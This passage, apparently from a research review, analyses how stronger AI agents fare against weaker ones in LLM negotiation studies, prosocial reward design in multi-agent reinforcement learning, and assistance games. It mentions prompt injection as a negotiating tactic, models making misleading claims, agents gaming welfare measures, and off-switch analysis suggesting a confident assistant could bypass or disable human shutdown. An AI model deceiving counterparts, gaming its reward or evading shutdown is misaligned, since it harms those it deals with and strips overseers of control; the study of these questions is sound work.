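The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance. The fairness ratings may also have hidden a real difference. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller,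 Opus's advantage when selling and its advantage when buying would have pulled the average in opposite directions.

Some participants had asked for a tough negotiator, but this made no statistically significant difference. Their agents were not clearly more likely to sell, and did not pay less when buying. When selling, their agents got about $6 more per item, but these participants had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap.

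Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away. After a five-minute chat about each person's tastes, an agent looked for a book that person would like. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

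These results suggest that adding a line to the strong agent's instructions may not protect weak counterparts. However, Project Deal's analysis of instructions covered only whether asking for aggression helped the user, so it doesn't show whether asking for restraint would have helped the other side.

Yale University has announced a larger, forthcoming analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, but it did not name the models or the winner in the announcement, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

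### Opening offers, information and turn order

Part of the advantage comes from the opening price. Ríos and colleagues had models play 100 games against themselves and compared the opening price with the final one. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means the games fall in the same order whether sorted by opening or final price. Many opening prices were round numbers such as 50, regardless of what the item had cost the seller.

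A model that makes an ambitious opening offer can do well against one that doesn't push back. In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained.

Models often fail to use another potential advantage, knowing what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiators what their partners valued. The negotiators considered this early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They often gave the partner what it wanted without asking for enough in return. When only one side had the information, that side often got less for its concessions than the other side did, and the opening offers affected the final agreement more than the two sides' preferences did.

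In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models and found that information helps most when its holder makes the offer. In one experiment, a seller and a buyer negotiated a single price through one offer and one reply. The experiment compared telling the seller exactly the most the buyer would pay with telling both sides only whether a profitable deal existed. Knowing the buyer's limit raised the seller's gain for all ten models when the seller made the offer, but left it unchanged or lower for nine of the ten when the buyer did. A seller that can only accept or refuse an offer has little use for knowing that limit.

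Turn order mattered even between identical models. When both sides knew the exact values and only one offer was allowed, a GPT-5.1 seller took 97.3% of the gain if it went first and 0.4% if it went second. With six messages, the shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Several other models also divided the gain more evenly in longer conversations, but a Grok 4.7 seller still took 98.7% when it went first and 17.4% when it went second.

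Part of a strong model's apparent advantage may therefore come from its role. In another game that Ríos and colleagues ran, one player proposes how to split 100 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 units as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. Proposing is an advantage in itself, but Gemini also got noticeably more than other proposers did, so the capability gap explains some but not all of why the split was uneven.

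### Skill or exploitation?

A negotiator can do the job well without exploiting the other side. A person who sends an agent to sell a bicycle expects it to try for a good price. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent can serve its client without taking unfair advantage of the other party.

The price differences in Project Deal fit this innocent reading. Haiku's users did worse than they would have with Opus, but that shows only that a better agent gets a larger share. Anthropic does not report how the division of gains compared with a fair standard, so we cannot tell from the prices alone which side of a deal was treated badly. For example, one seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. If the seller's limit had been $30 and the buyer's $80, as in the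 earlier example, the fair price would have been $55. Haiku's price would then have been $17 too low for the seller, and Opus's $10 too high for the buyer.

Zhu and colleagues treat a match between two strong models as the fair case, and the weaker side clearly loses compared with that baseline. The baseline shows what would have happened if both people had used equally good agents, but a strong agent that holds out for a good price isn't the reason the other person has a weaker one.

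Zhang, Chen, Henderson and Hammond went further in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* by comparing results with a fair division. They ran more than 5,000 games of up to ten players, using over 30 models. They varied how strongly the players' interests conflicted and how much reasoning a model could do before replying. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

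Their exploitation index compares outcomes with a fair baseline to show whether the stronger agent gets more than its share. In two of their games, dividing items and negotiating a treaty, the baseline is the Nash solution. In the third, participatory budgeting, players decide together which projects to fund, and the baseline is *Lindahl cost sharing*. In a simple case, each player pays for a project in proportion to its value to them. If a project costs $90 and is worth $120 to the strong player and $60 to the weak one, the strong player should pay $60 and the weak one $30. If the strong player bargains its contribution down to $40, the weak one has to pay $50. The weak player still gains $10 from the project, but it would have gained $30 under the fair division.

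More capable models raised the players' combined gains, and stronger agents also extracted more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve a model's results.

A weak agent can gain from the better deals a strong partner finds, yet still get less than an even share. Suppose two weak agents find deals worth 60 and get 30 each. A strong agent might find deals worth 100 and leave its weak partner 35, which is 15 less than an even share but 5 more than the partner would get with another weak agent. If the strong agent leaves it only 25, the weak agent gets less than an even share and less than it would with another weak agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable model does not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off.

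The type of game also matters, though two versions of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* describe its effect differently. In the thesis version, exploitation was strongest in item division and treaty bargaining, while in participatory budgeting, failures to coordinate limited the players more when money was scarce. In the conference version, treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games, and more capability did not always produce better results when competition was high.

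Erdogan and colleagues use a different measure, which doesn't need a fair division. They call a counteroffer *extractive* if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the proposer's gain and lowers both the partner's gain and the total. Their markets included cases like the following. Agent A starts with three units of X and one of Y, and agent B with one of X and three of Y. A unit of X is worth 45 to A and 95 to B, while a unit of Y is worth 55 to A and 5 to B.

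| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 8,100 |
| A gives 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 13,125 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 | 9,600 |

If B proposes the first trade and A answers with the second, A's counteroffer is extractive. But the second trade divides the gains more evenly than the first, and it is the Nash solution if the agents can only exchange whole units. If A answers with the third trade, A gets more than the Nash solution would give it. Extractive counteroffers show that agents are pursuing a larger share at the expense of the total, but don't by themselves show that anyone got less than a fair share.

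The experiments show that extractive bargaining can harm the other side. Erdogan and colleagues ran the same markets under different information rules, using two copies of the same model each time. Copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible combined gains when they knew only which resource the other preferred, but 90.8% when they knew each other's exact values. In the markets where one copy (B) had more opportunity to extract from the other (A), extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation with the fuller information. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum combined gains, while A's fell by 22.5% of that maximum. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, however, both sides gained from the extra information.

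Giving exact values to a mediator instead of the negotiators may avoid the problem. When a third copy of the model proposed a trade that maximised the total gain, and both sides had to accept it, full information produced nearly the best possible result. But a mediator with this goal would still propose the first trade in the table, which gives A only 30 of the 300.

Some weak agents accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal would. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to sell below its wholesale cost in 7.91% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.75%, compared with 0.50% for DeepSeek-R1. As buyers, the same two models went over budget in 11.76% and 6.25% of cases, compared with 1.69% for DeepSeek-R1. Sales below cost were most common when the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, and the seller should have refused to deal.

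These sales leave the seller below its disagreement point while the buyer gains, so they count as exploitation under every baseline used here. But the buyer never learns the wholesale cost, so it may be unable to tell that it has pushed the seller into a loss. The failure rates are also averages over many opponents, strong and weak, and they partly reflect a weak model's failure to follow its own instructions. Training a strong agent not to exploit others would prevent such deals only if the agent could also recognise when its partner was making a mistake.

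Overpayment is harder to excuse, because the seller knew both the item's retail price and that the buyer had agreed to pay more. Some of the weaker models paid above retail when their budgets exceeded the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget early in the conversation. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure.

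The methods that win negotiations range from harmless to dishonest. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes in a competition between AI negotiators. Prompt injection, or hiding instructions in a message to take control of the model that reads it, could also be highly effective. An agent that wins through warmth may leave its partner with a good deal, but prompt injection prevents the partner from bargaining at all.

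Language models can also make misleading claims when they bargain. In one trade examined by Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its partner objected, and they agreed on a more even split. A weaker partner might not have noticed, just as GPT-OSS-120B went along with a smaller model's false claim that scissors beat rock.

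## Rewards that count the weaker agent's welfare

Reciprocity and bargaining leave a weak agent with roughly what it can defend or win for itself. A *prosocial reward* is a training reward that includes a term for how other agents fare. If the strong agent gets a reward whenever the weak one eats an apple, it has a reason to leave apples behind, even if the weak agent can't retaliate or bargain. How many it leaves depends on how the reward combines the two agents' interests, and some common ways of combining them leave the weak agent with nothing.

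### Teams with one shared reward

The simplest prosocial reward is the same for every team member, such as the number of goals the team scores or the total its members collect. This avoids having to weigh one agent against another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when all agents have the same payoff, maximising the shared reward is the same as maximising the group's welfare.

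Many such teams are *heterogeneous*, meaning that their members differ. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list five kinds of difference: what agents observe, how their surroundings affect them, how their actions affect everything else, which rewards they receive, and how they choose actions. Their method measures how much two agents differ, but not which is weaker, and their stated training goal is the sum of all agents' rewards. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, count two agents as the same type if they can be swapped, with matching changes to states, actions and observations, without changing the value of any policy. They show that agents can differ in type even when they share a reward.

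For language models, "heterogeneous" covers models that differ in training, size or family. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models solve mathematics problems, with each model learning from its own answers and its partner's. When a model's partner scores half as well as the model does, the method halves the weight of the partner's answers in the model's training. In one pair, the stronger model's average score rose from 0.789 to 0.818 and the weaker model's from 0.635 to 0.755. However, the method uses the weaker model as a source of training data, and each model works alone after training.

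When agents do act together, a weak member counts towards a shared reward only through what it adds. Suppose one footballer scores with 40% of shots and a team-mate with 10%. Each time the team-mate shoots instead of passing to the better player, the team loses 0.3 goals on average. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses a football team like this to explain the *lazy agent* problem, in which the weaker player learns not to shoot and so never gets the practice that would make it better.

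Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) that language models can become lazy too. One agent planned how to solve a mathematics problem, another carried out the steps, and both were rewarded only for the final answer. Over training, the second agent's influence shrank, and it often returned blanks or copied the planner's text. The team's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Part of the cause was that the training formula favoured conversations with fewer turns. Correcting this and rewarding steps that influenced later ones, along with other changes, raised the score to 78.4. The two agents were copies of one model with different instructions, so an agent can become idle without starting out weaker.

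A shared reward can also require a team member to accept a loss. In Checkers, a game that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, an apple adds 10 points to one player's score or 1 to the other's, and a lemon subtracts the same amounts. Each player's reward is the sum of both scores. Lemons block the way to some of the apples, so the low scorer should eat them. If it eats one lemon and its partner then eats one apple, the low scorer loses 1 point and the partner gains 10, so the team gains 9. Avalos, Reymond and colleagues (2021), in *Local Advantage Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dec-POMDPs*, trained agents that played this way, and the high scorer got all the apples.

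The same researchers trained teams for battles in the video game StarCraft II, where the shared reward came from damaging enemies, killing them and winning. The reward included no penalty for losing a unit, so a death mattered only through its effect on the team's later rewards. On one map, six units faced 24 enemies. One unit learned to lure some of the enemies away and die while the others fought the rest, and the team won about 90% of its battles. Teams trained with the earlier methods in the comparison won none.

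Some methods credit each team member separately. The *difference reward* is what the team would lose if a default policy took the member's place, and the *Shapley value* averages this loss over every order in which the team could be assembled. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, one member has a difference reward of 10 and a Shapley value of 6.67. Both can help stop an agent from becoming lazy, but they measure its contribution rather than its welfare. A member that the team could replace with the default policy without losing reward has a difference reward of zero, even if it is faring badly.

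### Three ways to divide ten apples

A *welfare function* combines several agents' rewards into one number that training can maximise. Suppose a strong agent controls ten apples, each worth 3 to it and 1 to a weak agent. If it keeps *x* apples and gives the rest to the weak agent, its utility is 3*x* and the weak agent's is 10 − *x*.

| Welfare function | Quantity to maximise | Apples (strong, weak) | Utility (strong, weak) | Total utility |
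|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3*x* + (10 − *x*) | 10, 0 | 30, 0 | 30 |
| Nash product | 3*x*(10 − *x*) | 5, 5 | 15, 5 | 20 |
| Maximin | the smaller of 3*x* and 10 − *x* | 2.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 7.5 | 15 |

Maximising the sum gives the strong agent everything because each apple it hands over lowers the total by 2. Maximin counts only the utility of whoever is worse off, so it equalises utility, which here halves the total. Maximising the Nash product gives the Nash bargaining solution with both fallbacks set to zero. Since the designer sets the fallbacks, the strong agent can't improve its share by making threats.

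The answers also depend on what the numbers 3 and 1 mean. Suppose the designer scores the weak agent's apples at 4 each instead of 1, while nothing else about either agent changes. The sum now gives the weak agent all ten apples, and maximin gives it about 4.3. The Nash product still gives each agent five because rescaling doesn't affect it.

Designers can also choose a rule between the plain sum and maximin. *FairDICE* (2025) uses *α-fairness*, which replaces each utility *u* with *u*^(1−α)/(1−α), or with log *u* when α = 1, before adding the results. This approaches the plain sum as α approaches 0, gives the Nash product at α = 1, and approaches maximin when α is very large. In the apple example, the strong agent's share falls smoothly as α rises, from 7.5 apples at α = 0.5 to about 3.7 at α = 2.

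The allocation favoured by the *generalised Gini* function can change much more abruptly. The function sorts agents from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the worst off produces maximin. With two agents whose weights add up to 1, the strong agent keeps all ten apples if the worse-off agent's weight is 0.7, but only 2.5 apples if it is 0.8. The switch comes at 0.75, where the worse-off agent's weight is three times the other's, which cancels the strong agent's threefold advantage.

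The maximin score also depends on whether it is calculated for each day or from average returns. Suppose ten apples appear every day, and the strong agent takes all of them one day in four and leaves them all on the other three days. Each agent's return averages 7.5, the same as if they had split the apples by maximin every day. But applying maximin to each day separately gives every day a score of zero, because one agent gets nothing. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging each agent's returns first and then applying the welfare function. This suits an agent that can store apples, but not a weak agent that has to eat every day.

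### Penalties for inequality

Two older methods leave each agent with its own reward and subtract a penalty for unequal results. Researchers first used them to make equally able agents cooperate. In *inequity aversion*, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, agent *i* receives

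*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N*−1) · Σⱼ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N*−1) · Σⱼ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s ordinary reward, *N* is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so the formula compares smoothed rewards, *e*(*t*) = γλ*e*(*t*−1) + *r*(*t*), in which older rewards gradually fade. The penalty for being behind, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, is set by α (unrelated to the α in α-fairness), and the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt, is set by β. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

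Suppose an apple is worth a reward of 1, the strong agent's smoothed reward is 3, and the weak agent's is 1. The weak agent's penalty for being behind is 5 × (3 − 1) = 10, or ten apples, and the strong agent's penalty for being ahead is 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.1, or a tenth of an apple.

Without the smoothing, the strong agent's adjusted reward while it is ahead is 0.95 times its original reward plus 0.05 times the weak agent's, so it is still almost entirely selfish. The weak agent's adjusted reward is 6 times its original reward minus 5 times the strong agent's, so picking an apple is worth 6 to it and depriving the strong agent of one is worth 5. In the ten-apple example, β would have to exceed 0.75 for the strong agent to give up even one apple.

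Hughes and colleagues tested each penalty in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly did the cleaning and the group collected far more. This worked only if most of the group had the penalty. Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable", and unconditional cooperators were also exploitable in the negotiation games. In Harvest, a single envious agent could stop the others from overpicking by fining them, but each fine took 50 apples' worth of reward from its target, and the group lost huge amounts of reward this way.

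Simpler two-player games tested helping and harming separately. In one, a player started with all the apples and could send the uneaten ones to the other player. Agents with the guilt penalty sent apples even though this could only lower their own count. In another game, one player had twice as many apples as the other, who could press a button to destroy the richer player's apples. Envious agents pressed it, though this gained them no apples. So the guilt penalty is the useful one for a strong agent, but in the best settings it was a hundred times weaker than the envy penalty.

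*Social value orientation* (SVO) treats the two sides more evenly. Psychologists use the term for how much weight a person gives to others' welfare compared with their own, and recent work, such as *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), has applied it to language models. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward based on an angle:

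θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / *r*ᵢ)

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *w* · |θ_target − θᵢ|

A target of 0° represents selfishness, 45° equal rewards and 90° pure altruism. The strength of the penalty is set by *w*. With rewards of 3 and 1, the strong agent's angle is 18.4° and the weak agent's is 71.6°. Both are 26.6° from the equal-rewards target, so both receive the same penalty. But the penalty shrinks whether the gap closes by helping the weak agent or by hurting the strong one.

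McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In the equality scores below, 0 means that one agent received everything and 1 means that all received the same:

| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All equality-seeking (45°) | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
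| All altruistic (90°) | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The altruists had the highest total in this version of Harvest, but a few agents collected most of it. Every agent was trying to provide for the others, which required some agents to eat, and a minority specialised in eating. These agents all had the same abilities. If one had been much better at picking apples, it might well have become one of the eaters, and the high total would have hidden the unequal split.

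### Agents that differ from the start

Both methods treat a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody is being selfish, but a gap can appear between unequal agents even when everyone cooperates. Demir and colleagues tested both methods with unequal agents in Harvest and a two-player game called Coins.

In Coins, red and blue coins appear one at a time. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. In the version with unequal rewards, one player earns 1.5 per coin and the other earns 0.5. The high earner loses 3 when the low earner takes its coin, and the low earner loses 1 when the high earner takes its coin. In another version, the rewards are equal, but one player has the power to make only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps by taking the other's coin.

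Players trained only on their own rewards took every coin they could reach, and with unequal rewards their average return fell to zero. This happened because the effects on the pair cancel out if each player takes both colours equally often. Those effects are +1.5 and +0.5 when players take their own coins, and +0.5 and −2.5 when they take each other's. The special power hurt its owner because stealing filled the board with the owner's colour, and the other player, which was just as selfish, took most of those coins.

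Inequity aversion produced some cooperation in Coins, but the high earner in particular did not fully cooperate. SVO improved little on ordinary training. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low earners stopped moving under inequity aversion and attacked the high earners under SVO. The size of the inequity penalty helps to explain why the low earners stopped moving. Demir and colleagues used α = 3 in Harvest. If each of the five high earners had a smoothed reward of 3 and each low earner had 1, a low earner would lose 3/9 × 5 × 2 = 3.3 at every step. At 0.5 per apple, it would have to pick almost seven apples to offset one step's penalty.

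The attacks were harder to detect because low and high earners used their beams equally often. But the high earners spent more time knocked out of the game, which indicated that the low earners were aiming at them.

Demir and colleagues made three changes to both methods. One rescales each agent's smoothed reward *e* to (*e* − *e*_min)/(*e*_max − *e*_min), using the lowest and highest values that the agent has had so far. They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. Judged by years served, the betrayer looks like the victim. After rescaling, the betrayer has the best possible result (1) and the partner the worst (0).

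In the example with rewards of 3 and 1, suppose the strong agent's range is 0 to 4 and the weak agent's is 0 to 1. Their scores become 0.75 and 1. The weak agent no longer has a reason to attack, because its score is now higher.

Another change places heavier duties on more powerful agents. It multiplies each agent's penalties by a number φ, which is larger for agents whose actions have more effect. In Harvest, φ was only one and a half times as large for high earners and players with wide beams as for the others. Because φ multiplies the envy penalty as well as the guilt penalty, a powerful agent that fell behind would have a stronger reason than any other agent to attack. For example, a high earner under inequity aversion had φ = 6, which gave it a guilt weight of 0.3 and an envy weight of 18.

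With the remaining change, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent learns the scores of the agents it can see. For agents out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. This method assumes that reports are truthful. The software guaranteed that, but outside a simulator a strong agent might gain by reporting a falsely low score.

With all three changes, both players in Coins learned to take mainly their own coins when rewards were unequal, and those trained with inequity aversion took only their own. In Harvest, low earners went back to picking apples, and the two groups were knocked out equally often. When five players had wide beams, standard inequity aversion had raised everyone's returns but widened the gap between the groups. The new methods narrowed it. The experiments compare the old methods only with versions that include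 all three changes, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

These results are some of the most direct evidence on unequal agents, but the inequalities were modest. A high earner got three times as much from an apple as a low earner, but both could move, pick and shoot equally well. Players with ordinary beams could still hit those with wide ones. All players used the same learning method and network size, so none was a slower learner or a poorer planner. Every player also trained with the prosocial reward. The experiments therefore don't show whether a strong agent with this reward would treat a nearly helpless partner well.

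*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes a method that needs no reports. Each agent observes what happened to another and assumes it was worth as much to that agent as it would have been to itself. In one test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples at 2 instead of 1, so the estimates were wrong. The agents using these estimates still divided the rewards more evenly, and left the poorest agent better off, than agents that knew everyone's true rewards. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with twice the reward. Accurate information about a weak agent's reward therefore doesn't guarantee it a larger share.

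### Who sets the weights?

All these methods use numbers that somebody has to choose, and the choice can determine whether the weak agent gets any food. Raising a Gini weight from 0.7 to 0.8 increases its share from nothing to 7.5 apples. The principle that powerful agents should have heavier duties doesn't settle what the numbers should be, because it can be unclear who is powerful. In the version of Coins with the special power, Demir and colleagues gave the player with that power a lower φ than its partner (8 against 13.5 under inequity aversion, and 1.5 against 4.5 under SVO).

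Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the weights during training, and McKee and colleagues suggest evolutionary search for the best mix of orientations. But someone still has to choose the score that a search improves. McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the SVO penalty that gave the highest total return among altruists, a measure they later found could hide inequality. If designers choose weights to maximise the total, they bring back the plain sum, which gave the weak agent no apples.

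The best reply is that nobody can avoid choosing weights. Ordinary training gives the weak agent's welfare a weight of zero. All the welfare functions agree when there is only one agent, but they stop agreeing once a second agent's interests count, whether or not the designer has thought about it. Writing the weights down at least lets other people object to them.

Some decisions are also the same under every reasonable set of weights. If an orchard has more apples than the strong agent can pick, removing the weak agent from the map lowers the sum, the Nash product and the minimum. When the measures do conflict, a designer who uses the Nash product doesn't have to choose a scale but still has to choose a zero point. If the weak agent needs two apples to survive, and the designer counts only the apples it gets beyond those two, the product becomes 3*x*(8 − *x*) and the weak agent's share rises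 from five apples to six.

### Satisfying the measure without helping

An agent might also learn to improve its welfare score without helping the weak agent. If the strong agent has 3 apples and the weak one has 1, destroying two of the strong agent's apples removes every inequality penalty but leaves the weak agent as poor as before. The low earners that attacked high earners in Harvest had learned a version of this, as had the envious agents that destroyed a richer player's apples.

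The sum, the Nash product and maximin never rise when one agent loses and nobody gains, so a strong agent can't improve them by destroying things. Inequity aversion and SVO lack this property because they reward small gaps between agents, however those gaps arise. This is a good reason to train a strong agent with a welfare function rather than a penalty for inequality.

Other loopholes are harder to close. One arises because each agent is scored against its own range, so a weak agent with a low maximum can count as doing well. Suppose again that the strong agent scores 0.75 on its own scale and the weak agent has a reward of 1. If the weak agent's best reward so far is 4, its score is 0.25 and the strong agent incurs a guilt penalty. If the weak agent's best so far is 1, its score is 1 and there is no penalty. A strong agent could therefore reduce its future penalties by never letting the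 weak one do well. The formula implies this, but Demir and colleagues did not observe it.

Designers can look for such behaviour by tracking results that the reward doesn't include. McKee and colleagues used the median agent's return, which falls if a few agents take everything. But one measure is rarely enough. In Harvest with inequity aversion, the high earners scored well on sustainability, meaning they kept finding apples throughout the game, partly because the low earners had stopped competing for them.

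All these measures also assume that a weak agent's reward shows what is good for it. In a simulator this is true by definition because the designer writes the reward, and the designer can also give the strong agent access to it. People have no such reward number. An agent trained to maximise a stand-in for a person's welfare, such as money received or tasks completed, could increase it while giving the person something they did not want.

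## Assistance games: serving a weaker party whose goals are unknown

To count a person's welfare in its reward, an AI needs to know what that person wants, but people cannot write this down completely. An *assistance game* is a model in which an AI shares a person's reward but does not know what it is, and so has to infer it from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out this model and named it after inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring someone's reward from their behaviour. However, an assistant should not simply adopt the reward it infers. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should help the person get coffee, not seek coffee for itself.

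### How the game works

An assistance game is a Markov game with two players, a person and an assistant, and a single reward function that pays both the same amount. The reward depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The assistant starts with only a *prior*, a probability for each possible θ. When the person acts, the assistant updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

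P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the values of θ that remain plausible. The term P(action | θ), called the *human model*, is the probability that a person who wanted θ would have acted this way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. The person can make two items. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and ⅓, with an average of ⅙. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × ⅚ = 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

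A person who understands the robot can do better by teaching it. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and a mixed pair is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a mixed pair would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 by making the mixed pair and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. The shared reward leads the person to teach and the robot to learn, so nobody has to program either behavior.

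The robot can make up to 50 times as many items as the person, but the two items the person makes determine what the robot makes. A weak agent therefore only has to make its wishes clear, whereas under reciprocity it needed some power to punish.

Finding the best strategies is hard because the assistant must plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

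### Why an uncertain assistant defers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

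Suppose the robot thinks there is a 75% chance that the action is worth 4 to the person and a 25% chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. A person who always judges correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. The robot defers because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good, which the robot doesn't know. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than both acting at once and not acting at all.

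Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *e*) − 1.5*e*, which falls below 1.5 once *e* exceeds one third. The more certain the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes it takes to remove its reason to wait:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
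|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 33% |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 7.3% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

A wider capability gap can weaken an assistant's reason to defer to a person, because the assistant becomes more certain and the person's judgement becomes worse in comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. That seems right for a toddler, but by the same calculation a sufficiently confident assistant should bypass an adult.

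A designer could make the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants. This strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows when the assistant has more actions to choose from. In their game, the assistant can learn about the action's value only from the person. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

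### When the person makes mistakes

Many assistance games model the human with *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). The rationality parameter β is 0 for a person who chooses at random and large for one who almost always chooses the best option. When two options differ in value by one unit, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). An error rate of 30% therefore corresponds to a β of about 0.85, and an error rate of 0.7% to a β of about 5.

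Suppose a person errs 30% of the time, and the assistant initially considers each option equally likely to be the one they prefer. If the person's first choice is a mistake, an assistant that assumes β = 5 becomes 99.3% sure of the wrong preference. With the correct model, it would be only 70% sure.

The difference matters when the assistant can take a risky action. Suppose the action gains 1 if the assistant has read the preference correctly and loses 10 if it hasn't. The overconfident assistant expects to gain 0.993 − 0.067 = 0.93 and goes ahead. With the correct model, it would expect to lose 2.3 and hold back. Observing more choices helps, but slowly. After three, there is still a 22% chance that most were mistakes, which would leave the overconfident assistant at least 99.3% sure of the wrong preference.

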